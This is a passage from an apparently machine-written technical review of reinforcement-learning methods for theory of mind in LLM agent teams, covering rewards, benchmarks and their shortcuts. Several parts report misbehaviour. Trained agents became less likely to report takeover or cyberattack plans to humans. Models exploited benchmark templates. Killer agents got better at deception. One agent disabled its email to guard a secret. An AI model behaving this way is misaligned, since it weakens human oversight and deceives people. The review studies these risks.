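
$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $W$ is an original matrix, $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. A matrix with 1,536 rows and columns has about 2.4 million entries. With $r=8$, as in this run, its $A$ and $B$ together have fewer than 25,000, so the method needs little memory.

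Training begins with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. Their product is zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the original and can change only as $B$ moves away from zero. The learning rate, which controls how far $B$ moves at each step, started at 0.000001 in this run and fell steadily towards zero. The optimizer, AdamW, usually changes a number by no more than about the learning rate per step, so 200 steps could move an entry of $B$ by roughly 0.0001 at most. The largest entry reached about 0.00004, and no weight in the model changed by more than about 0.000007.

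A change this small affects an answer only where two words were almost equally likely. On the 39 training items, the copies trained on game questions answered exactly as the untrained model did. The two ToMAS copies matched the untrained model on 37 and 38 items and differed only by minor paraphrases on the rest. Ishfaq and Melo confirmed that the test had loaded the adapters, so a loading failure does not explain the matching answers.

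A learning rate of one in a million is common when developers train all of a model's weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* says that LoRA typically needs a rate 20 to 100 times higher, and that people often keep the lower rate by mistake. It also reports that LoRA works as well as full training in reinforcement learning, even when $r$ is small, so the adapters themselves were probably not the obstacle.

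### Rewards without learning

The training logs gave no obvious sign of trouble, because every run kept earning rewards:

| Training items | Seed | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMAS | 42 | 0.417 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.125 |
| ToMAS | 43 | 0.417 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.875 |
| LLM-Coordination | 42 | 0.667 | 0.250 | 0.583 | 0.250 |
| LLM-Coordination | 43 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.167 | 0.500 |

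These numbers measure how often a nearly untrained model met a very loose standard. They vary because each is an average over a few answers, and some items are easier than others. Showing that the model had learned would have required comparing its rewards with the untrained model's on the same items.

The logged averages also don't show how much the model could have learned at a better rate. The 16 values average about 0.49, which could mean that every answer had an even chance of passing, or that half the items always passed and the other half never did. In the first case, only one group in eight would have equal rewards, and in the second, every group would. The actual share is somewhere in between, since $B$ did move a little.

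The run shows that the software can execute the whole pipeline, from presenting the items and scoring the answers to updating the adapters and testing the result. It provides no evidence on whether training on coordination failures helps.

### What a conclusive study needs

Ishfaq and Melo call for a learning rate that actually changes the model, a larger benchmark, and scoring based on what answers mean, done either by people or by software that can compare meanings. They also want training and test items to come from the same kind of work. Nearly all their training items came from MetaGPT's software projects, while the held-out items came from general research questions.

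With only 28 items in the test, small improvements are hard to tell from luck. If training led the model to pass five more items and fail none that it had passed before, a standard sign test would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With six more items passed and no new failures, the result would be statistically significant.

Even a clear improvement would not show whether it mattered that the items came from real failures, because any set of questions about partners might have helped just as much. The researchers therefore say that a study would also need a control group trained on equally difficult items that people made up.

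For GRPO, equal difficulty should mean that the untrained model passes both sets equally often, with pass rates spread similarly across items. Otherwise one set would produce more groups with mixed rewards and give the model more to learn from. The two sets should also match in length, answer format and scoring. The LLM-Coordination questions matched the ToMAS items in number and reward format, but the researchers did not match their difficulty.

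### Rewarding the whole team's result

A reward can instead depend on whether the team completes its task. Then nobody has to read a trace or write a reference answer, and an agent gets no reward for describing its partner's needs well if it then ignores them.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as a chief executive and up to eight specialists. All the agents shared the same weights, and the training program assigned the same advantage to everything they wrote in a run. After 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks had risen from 46.3% to 51.8%, and the share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work had risen from 40% to 67%. Some of the improvement may simply have come from agents getting better at their own share of the work.

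The same training had the worrying side effect of making agents less likely to report to a human when, in tests, other agents planned a takeover or a cyberattack. The trained agents still refused to take part. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, but they have not tested that explanation.

A shared reward also gives the same score to the agent that made the mistake and the one that did its job. If the Spotify run fails, the training program makes the Spotify agent's clear request less likely along with the Supervisor's poor reply. Over many runs, training should still favor useful messages, but slowly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) adds that agents may contribute little and still receive the reward, and that GRPO can become unstable with several agents unless the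 program calculates advantages separately for each one.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, compared a shared reward with one for each useful message. In their training task, a team has to choose the option with the highest total rating, but each agent sees only part of the table of ratings. Software can calculate how likely each agent should consider the right option, $y^*$, given the information $K_i$ that the agent has. The team's "surprisal" is

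$$\Phi=-\sum_i\log_2 P(y^*\mid K_i)$$

The reward for sharing a rating depends on how much it reduces this number. If a rating raises the probability of the right option from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two teammates, the number falls by two bits. A rating that everyone already knows earns nothing, so the reward depends on what the partners know. Agents can also earn rewards for asking useful questions and for using the answers. To stop agents from inventing helpful ratings, the program rewards a statement only if it is true and the speaker had evidence for it.

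The researchers trained copies of three small models with these rewards and other copies with the team's result alone. They then tested both on seven collaboration tasks that neither had trained on:

| Model | Average gain, team result only | Average gain, information rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |

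Both kinds of copy started from the same model and used the same training task, so the comparison is a good example of a matched control. The detailed rewards clearly worked better overall, although differences on single tasks were often no larger than the variation between runs.

The researchers also labeled failures in the conversations using the MAST taxonomy. Agents ignored a teammate's input in 22.8% of conversations after training with information rewards, down from 26.3%. Information withholding stayed at about 18.5%, even though the training rewarded sharing. But when the researchers directly counted the private facts disclosed on HiddenBench, one of the test tasks, they found that all three models shared more. The MAST label may therefore be too crude to detect the improvement.

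The researchers can calculate these rewards only because they built the table and know who has seen which part of it. In a software project, nobody can calculate a message's value in bits.

### Giving credit to individual steps

Another approach is to reward each step of a conversation. Ishfaq and Melo cite *MARO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) as an example. The models in *MARO* played murder mysteries, in which the villagers try to identify a killer and vote them out. But according to the paper's formulas, every action receives the player's final result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so a villager's excellent question counts as a bad action if the villagers lose.

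In the simpler games against untrained killers, a language model scored trained villagers 60.5 for the quality of their interaction and untrained villagers 50.2. But the trained villagers won only 25.6% of these games, compared with 40.7% for untrained villagers. In the more complex games, they won 42.7%, compared with 58.1%. Trained killers won more of the complex games than untrained killers, 53.1% compared with 41.9%, but about as many of the simpler ones. Cai and colleagues present the training as a clear improvement in social skill, which is hard to reconcile with the villagers' lower win rates.

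Other methods try to identify which agents contributed. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) bases each agent's learning signal on how much that agent added to the joint result. *Advancing Language Multi-Agent Learning with Credit Re-Assignment for Interactive Environment Generalization* (2025) uses a separate critic model to score every action 0 or 1. This takes little compute, but the critic may misread a conversation, as other model judges do. Rerunning the team from each step, as Shen and colleagues did with single agents, would be more reliable but would take far more compute.

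Developers can also reward a step within an agent's reasoning. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) examined a model's mistakes on questions about stories and found that it often confused the person holding a belief with the person the belief was about. The paper therefore had the model label both and rewarded correct labels. A ToMAS item could similarly give separate credit for naming what the partner needs and for choosing the right action. With more possible scores than 0 and 1, fewer groups would contain only equal rewards.

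### Rewarding predictions about a partner

A trace records what each agent did next, so software can check a prediction of a partner's next action against the trace without a rater. Almost every step of every trace could become a training item, including steps from the hundreds of traces that Ishfaq and Melo rejected.

The idea predates the current work on language-model teams. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposed rewarding agents for predicting one another's beliefs. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) suggest that companies have their agents place "bets" on what other agents will do, then compare the bets with what happens. They propose this as a test, but how well the bets match could also serve as a reward.

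*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used GRPO to reward predictions in a hide-and-seek game. In each of 50 rounds, two players choose between two places. If they choose the same place, the seeker gains a point and the hider loses one. If they choose different places, the hider gains a point and the seeker loses one. Just under half of the available reward was for predicting the opponent's next choice. Nearly all the rest was for responding correctly to that choice, and was given only if the prediction was right.

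After 600 training updates, the model averaged 38.3 points as seeker and 33.4 as hider against a program that repeats winning choices and changes losing ones. Against a program that models how its opponent learns, it averaged 1.0 and 0.5 in those roles. It lost to GPT-5.4 in both roles. The researchers have no scores from just before this training, so it is unclear how much of the model's skill came from the reward.

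In another run, the reward depended on how close the model's prediction came to the true probability of the opponent's next choice. The model's stated prediction, best reply and final action agreed more than 99% of the time, but its predictions had a mean squared error of 0.117, worse than the 0.078 it would have got by always answering 50%. Xie and colleagues suspect that the situations in new games differed from those in the training data, which they had collected only once.

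The reward may have contributed. Consistent answers earned up to 0.15 points, however good or bad the prediction was. On the test games, a perfect prediction would have earned only about 0.08 more than always answering 50%, so the model could gain more by being consistent than by learning to predict its opponent.

Prediction has a more basic weakness as a reward for teamwork. It trains an agent to predict what its partner will do (literal theory of mind), but not to act on that prediction. A Supervisor could correctly predict that the Spotify agent will ask for the token again and still not send it. Many of a partner's actions are also routine, such as running the tests after changing the code, so an agent could earn most of the reward without considering what its partner knows.

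In *ToM2Vec*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) had more success by training an agent to predict its partner's reasoning, not just its next action. During training, two copies of Qwen3-8B play together, and software compresses the partner's written reasoning into ten vectors. The other agent learns to produce similar vectors from what it can see, before it reasons about its own move. This is supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, and it uses neither human labels nor the result of the game.

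Training also raised the agent's average Overcooked score from 94.7 to 106.7 and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 62% to 71%. The agent correctly predicted its partner's next action in Overcooked 64.0% of the time, up from 55.3%. An agent trained to describe its partner's reasoning in words scored only 97.6 in Overcooked, so the form of the prediction seems to matter as well as its content.

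However, the method needs the partner's written reasoning during training, and both agents must run on the same model so that their vectors are comparable. These requirements are easy to meet when a model plays with a copy of itself, but hard with existing public traces, many of which come from closed models such as GPT-4o.

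## What models learn from training on theory-of-mind items

The ToMAS run left its model practically unchanged, so the evidence about what such training teaches comes from studies that used invented stories and conversations. In most of these studies, models scored much higher on the kind of question they were trained on, but it is less clear how much else improved.

### One model, seven training sets

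In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on questions from three datasets. Hi-ToM consists of computer-generated stories in which people enter a room, move an object and leave one at a time. Its questions go up to the fourth order, as in "Where does Ann think Ben thinks Cleo thinks Dan thinks the ball is?" ExploreToM contains stories that a search program selected because they are hard for models. FANToM, described earlier, uses conversations that people join and leave.

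The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each of the seven possible combinations of three datasets. They used an algorithm related to GRPO that compares each reward with the average for the whole batch, not just with other answers to the same prompt. A correct answer earned 1 point, and using the required format earned 0.1. They then tested every copy on new questions from the three datasets and on OpenToM, a set of stories that no copy had trained on.

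| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4% | 27.0% | 57.5% | 59.2% |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9% | 18.5% | 56.9% | 59.9% |
| FANToM | 41.7% | 91.5% | 54.4% | 59.9% |
| ExploreToM | 37.1% | 14.5% | 85.1% | 60.0% |
| Hi-ToM and FANToM | 71.7% | 93.0% | 59.5% | 61.8% |
| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | 81.2% | 24.0% | 83.2% | 61.2% |
| FANToM and ExploreToM | 42.5% | 91.0% | 79.0% | 56.9% |
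| All three | 81.2% | 92.0% | 81.1% | 59.4% |

Every copy improved greatly on the datasets it was trained on, but none clearly improved on OpenToM. With about 600 OpenToM questions, each score is uncertain by about plus or minus four percentage points, so the results rule out a large improvement but not a small one.

The rise on FANToM from 27% to about 92% is less impressive than it looks, because the questions have two options and guessing would score 50%. The untrained model usually chose the wrong option, presumably because it answered from its own knowledge rather than the character's. Reversing all its answers would have given it 73%.

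The new skill also didn't transfer to a different question about the same conversations. When asked to list every character who knew a fact or could answer a question, the FANToM-trained copy scored 40.9%, compared with 43.0% for the untrained model. If the trained copy judged each of five characters correctly 92% of the time, it should have got about 66% of the lists completely right.

The FANToM-trained copy scored 90% on OpenToM's simplest location questions, up from 79%. This was the one possible sign of transfer, but it may well be chance, because the test had only 100 such questions and two of the other three copies trained on FANToM scored below 79%.

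### Why fourth-order questions became the easiest

Sarangi and Salam also trained copies on Hi-ToM questions of particular orders:

| Orders trained on | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Fourth only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The copy trained on the first three orders scored higher on fourth-order questions than on any others, although it had not been trained on them and people would find them hardest. Training on fourth-order questions alone nearly halved the score on first-order ones. The researchers conclude that the copies had learned to exploit regularities in the story templates, which they call "hacking".

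The 94.2% alone is weak evidence for this. The same copy did at least as well as the untrained model on first-order questions, and a model that tracks beliefs imperfectly could also do best on fourth-order questions if their answers are easier to guess.

Higher-order questions are easier to guess because of how the stories work. Suppose five people leave a room one at a time, and Ben leaves before Cleo. What Ben thinks Cleo thinks and what Cleo thinks Ben thinks both depend only on what happened before Ben left. So the answer to a nested question is where the object was when the first of the people it names left. A fourth-order question names four of the five people, so in four cases out of five it includes the first person to leave, and the answer is where the object was at that point.

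A model could exploit this by ignoring the names and always answering with the object's location when the first person left. If each later person has an even chance of moving the object before leaving, and never puts it back where it was, this rule is right on questions of order $k$ with probability

$$P_k=\sum_{j=1}^{6-k}\frac{\binom{5-j}{k-1}}{\binom{5}{k}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{j-1}$$

The fraction is the chance that the first of the named people to leave was the $j$th to leave overall, and the power of one half is the chance that nobody had moved the object since the first departure. For orders one to four, the rule would score 39%, 61%, 78% and 90%, while the copy trained only on fourth-order questions scored 35%, 53%, 73% and 86%.

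The real stories are more complicated, so the match doesn't prove that the copy learned this exact rule. But we would expect such a match from a model that largely ignores whose beliefs the question is about. The result of training on fourth-order questions alone is therefore much better evidence of template exploitation than the 94.2% is.

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found another shortcut in Hi-ToM: answer with the object's location when the first person named in the question leaves. This rule was right 95% of the time overall and 99% on third- and fourth-order questions. The copy trained on fourth-order questions can't have been using it, because that copy scored 35% on first-order questions. Those questions name only one person, so the rule amounts to correct reasoning there and would have produced a far higher score.

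To find such shortcuts, the researchers showed a language model some sample questions and asked it to suggest simple rules. They programmed each rule and tried it on other questions. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether superficial features, such as the length of an option, predicted the correct answer.

Four of the eight datasets examined had shortcuts, including all three that Sarangi and Salam trained on. OpenToM had none. The lack of transfer may therefore come from the training data rather than from a limit on what reinforcement learning can teach a small model.

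### Training that carried over to new questions

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* tested this by training the same 7B model on OpenToM. Its score on new OpenToM questions rose from 46.4% to 89.1%. Its scores also rose on two datasets it had not trained on, from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, a set of conversations, and from 62.0% to 71.0% on ExploreToM. The ExploreToM gain is less convincing, because two simple rules together are enough to answer 87% of its questions. Training the model on ExploreToM instead lowered its Hi-ToM score from 43.6% to 35.3%.

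They also changed a few words in each story so that the right answer flipped, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". The trained model scored 81.2% on the changed OpenToM stories. From the two scores, one can calculate the smallest possible share of its originally correct answers that it also got right after the change:

$$\frac{0.891+0.812-1}{0.891}\approx 0.79$$

The figure was only 0.59 for a copy trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the reference answers. In most cases, the reinforcement-trained model was evidently using the facts that determine the answer. This resembles the partner swap described earlier, although here the model only answered questions about the characters.

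Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, report much larger gains. They used GRPO to train models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM and on Hi-ToM questions up to the third order. On unseen fourth-order questions, a 7B model's accuracy rose from 17.8% to 94.5%, and the smallest model's rose from 23.8% to 85.8%. The 7B model also improved from 54.9% to 81.1% on ToMi, a dataset it had not trained on.

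But ToMi also consists of template stories in which characters move objects. According to *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, two rules about the object's first and last locations answer about 75% of ToMi's questions without tracking beliefs.

Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve theory-of-mind benchmarks without simulating anyone's mental states. The 1.5B model's responses became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM score nearly doubled. Supervised fine-tuning, which didn't train the models to reason in writing, worked about as well as reinforcement learning.

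The 7B model's reasoning was more substantial. The researchers removed its final sentence, which often contained the answer, and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3%. The reasoning clearly contained useful information, though a shortcut written out in the text could also have raised accuracy.

*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva et al., 2026) used GRPO to train models to write an if-then rule linking a character's belief to the character's action before answering. For example, if a barista believes that the jug contains oat milk, she will use it for the customer who asked for oat milk. Across five model sizes and four benchmarks, accuracy averaged 74.2% with this method, compared with 67.0% for training with free-form reasoning and 45.5% without training.

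The reward depended only on the answer and the format, so a model could earn full marks by following a meaningless rule. All the test questions also came from the benchmarks used in training. Still, models don't always find Hi-ToM's shortcuts during training, since the 7B model reached only 57% on that dataset. It had trained on far fewer Hi-ToM stories than the models of Lu and colleagues.

### From answering questions to working with a partner

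The studies so far changed the models' weights, but none had the models work in a team. Sivakumaran and colleagues did so by training an agent to predict a compressed version of its partner's reasoning, which improved its results in Overcooked, as the previous section described. The trained agent also worked better with partners that were not used in its training. Replacing the untrained agent with the trained one raised the average score by 17 points with GPT-5.4 as the partner and by about 8 points with a small Gemma model.

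This is good evidence that the agent had learned more than the habits of its training partner. But the researchers tested it on the same games it had trained on, so the results don't show that the skill carries over to new tasks. The agent's higher rate of deals in the negotiation game could also be due to chance (p = 0.08).

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, improved teamwork without training any weights. They built agents that reason about a partner to different depths. A zero-order agent ignores its partner's reasoning, a first-order agent assumes its partner is zero-order, and a second-order agent assumes its partner is first-order. In one game, two agents repeatedly choose A or B and earn points only when their choices differ:

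| Pair of agents | Points out of 75 | Steps to finish an Overcooked task |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order and zero-order | 0 | 100.0 |
| Zero-order and first-order | 75 | 44.2 |
| First-order and first-order | 0 | 96.4 |
| First-order and second-order | 75 | 48.9 |
| Second-order and second-order | 0 | 83.5 |

Two first-order agents fail because each expects the other to stick with its usual choice, so both adjust in the same way, like two drivers who swerve to the same side of a narrow road. More reasoning about a partner therefore does not always help. The adaptive agent counts how often each assumed depth of reasoning has correctly predicted its partner's actions and uses the most successful one. In the Overcooked comparison by Sivakumaran and colleagues, this method produced about a third as much improvement as their training.

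The result also suggests a risk in training every member of a team on the same partner-modelling items, since the agents might all learn to reason to the same depth and then interfere with each other. Testing them only with copies of themselves would not show how well they adapt to other partners.

None of the question-answering studies above shows that training on questions about mental states makes a model a better teammate. The best evidence of better teamwork on new tasks comes from the previous section, where information rewards improved small models on unfamiliar collaboration tasks, but those models learned by exchanging facts with partners rather than by answering such questions.

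### A narrow and ageing supply of failures

Items built from real failures can contain regularities that allow shortcuts, as template stories can. In ToMAS, 36 of the 39 training items come from MetaGPT, where the same roles hand over the same kinds of document in every run. A model could learn that the engineer has usually missed something in the product manager's requirements, and answer accordingly without working out what either agent knows.

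Loose scoring makes this easier. Both answers that passed Ishfaq and Melo's held-out test contain the phrase "the acting agent should". If a 20-word answer and a 20-word reference answer both contained that phrase, the answer would need only one more matching word, in the right order, to exceed the pass mark used in training.

Developers can limit how many items come from each framework, and they can change the names of roles to see whether a model's answers still make sense. They can also look for simple rules that answer many items correctly, as in the audit of the story datasets, although 39 items are too few to do this reliably. A trained model needs two tests, one with new tasks from the training framework and one with a framework it has never seen. Ishfaq and Melo ran only the second. Without the first, a failure could mean that the model learned nothing or that it learned something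 that works only in MetaGPT.

The items also become outdated as models change. GPT-4o made the mistakes behind 30 of the 39 training items, and a current model may not make them. If it already answers an item correctly nearly every time, most of its groups of answers to that item will have equal rewards and provide no training signal. The set also lacks the mistakes that newer models make but GPT-4o did not.

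Before training, a developer should therefore have the current model answer each item several times and keep those it gets right only some of the time. New traces from the team that will use the model would be better still. The developer should keep the old items as a separate test, because a model can start making old mistakes again after further training.

### Wrong answers and missing contrasts

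A misread trace can produce a wrong reference answer, as the earlier section on agreement showed. In reinforcement learning, an item with a wrong reference answer pushes the model away from the right answer. If the errors are random and each of these items pushes as hard as a correct one, the net push towards right answers is $1-2e$ of its full strength, where $e$ is the share of items with wrong reference answers. For example, if 10% are wrong, 80% of the push remains.

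But the errors may not be random. If raters repeatedly mistook a Supervisor's sensible first step for an ignored request, the model would learn to abandon sensible plans in that situation, even if the other items were good. Having a second person answer the items blind would catch some of these errors, as would replaying the run with the reference action where possible.

Even perfectly labeled failures can teach a model to ask, explain or check when it doesn't need to. Every ToMAS item comes from a moment when an agent failed to take account of its partner. If the better action is usually one of these three, a model can earn rewards by always choosing one of them. In a real team, it would then interrupt partners who already have what they need. Ishfaq and Melo did not test for this.

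The other research teams tried to keep similar biases out of their training sets. Lu and colleagues removed yes-or-no questions because 22% of ExploreToM's answers were "yes" and only 4% were "no". In early trials, this imbalance had kept the models from learning to reason correctly. Sarangi and Salam added questions about true beliefs and plain facts to their FANToM training set.

For team failures, the natural remedy is to pair each item with one in which the partner already has the information and the agent should continue without explaining. A developer can look for such moments in successful runs, or create them by adding a message to the failed trace that tells the partner what it needs to know. An agent that always explains would get only the original item in each pair right, so it would earn no reward if both answers had to be correct.

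When a twin is made by adding a message to an original item, a model could learn to use the presence of that message as a cue. Some of the original items should therefore also contain an extra message, with information that doesn't affect the decision.

### Testing on the failures used for training

A model trained on an item from a trace may memorize the answer. Ishfaq and Melo checked that no trace supplied both a training item and a held-out item. The held-out items also came from a different framework than the training items, which makes accidental overlap less likely.

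When the training and test sets come from the same framework, comparing trace numbers is not enough to keep them separate, because two models may have worked on the same programming task and produced different traces with the same requirements and similar mistakes. The developer should assign whole tasks to training or testing before anyone writes an item. Published items can also end up in the training data of later models, so a long-lived benchmark needs some private items or a regular supply of new ones.

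Reruns by Luan and colleagues showed that many failures don't recur when a run is repeated unchanged. A developer who reran only the failed runs used for training could therefore wrongly credit the training for failures that would have disappeared anyway. The untrained model has to repeat the same runs for comparison, and the trained model should also be tested on tasks that supplied no training items.

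### Better partner modelling can also serve deception

An agent that knows what its partner believes can correct the partner's mistaken beliefs or exploit them. Both Oh and colleagues and *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* mention manipulation as a possible misuse of their training methods, but neither tested for it.

Some indirect evidence supports the concern. Sivakumaran and colleagues tested their agent in Decrypto, a game in which one player gives a teammate clues to a secret code while an opponent tries to work out the code from the same clues. Their training raised the agent's success from 10.4% to 14.8% as the teammate and from 87.4% to 93.5% as the opponent, so the same skill helped both sides.

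In the murder mysteries from the previous section, training helped the killers win the complex games but did not help the villagers. Killers win by hiding their role, so this suggests they got better at deception. But the training rewarded winning, so they may have learned to mislead without getting better at modelling the other players.

Poor partner modelling can also be dangerous. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents with email accounts and control of their own computers misbehave. One agent disabled its email program to protect a secret, without reliably checking that the secret had been deleted. Shapira and colleagues argue that unreliable theory of mind can lead to such disproportionate actions, but they also cite work in which agents with better theory of mind behaved more strategically. Their study didn't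 vary the agents' theory of mind, so it can't show how much either effect matters.

If practice on one set of stories barely helps with another, as the narrow results of question training suggest, it is also unlikely to produce a skilled manipulator. Training that transfers better would raise more concern about manipulation, which ordinary cooperation scores could miss.

A negotiating agent can earn more by finding a deal that suits everyone or by misleading the others. In the negotiation game of Sivakumaran and colleagues, the trained agent's own score rose from 59.2 to 65.6, and the average across all parties rose from 54.7 to 59.2, so its gain did not come at the group's expense. A direct test for deception would give an agent a private reason to leave its partner with a false belief and measure how often it does so before and after training.
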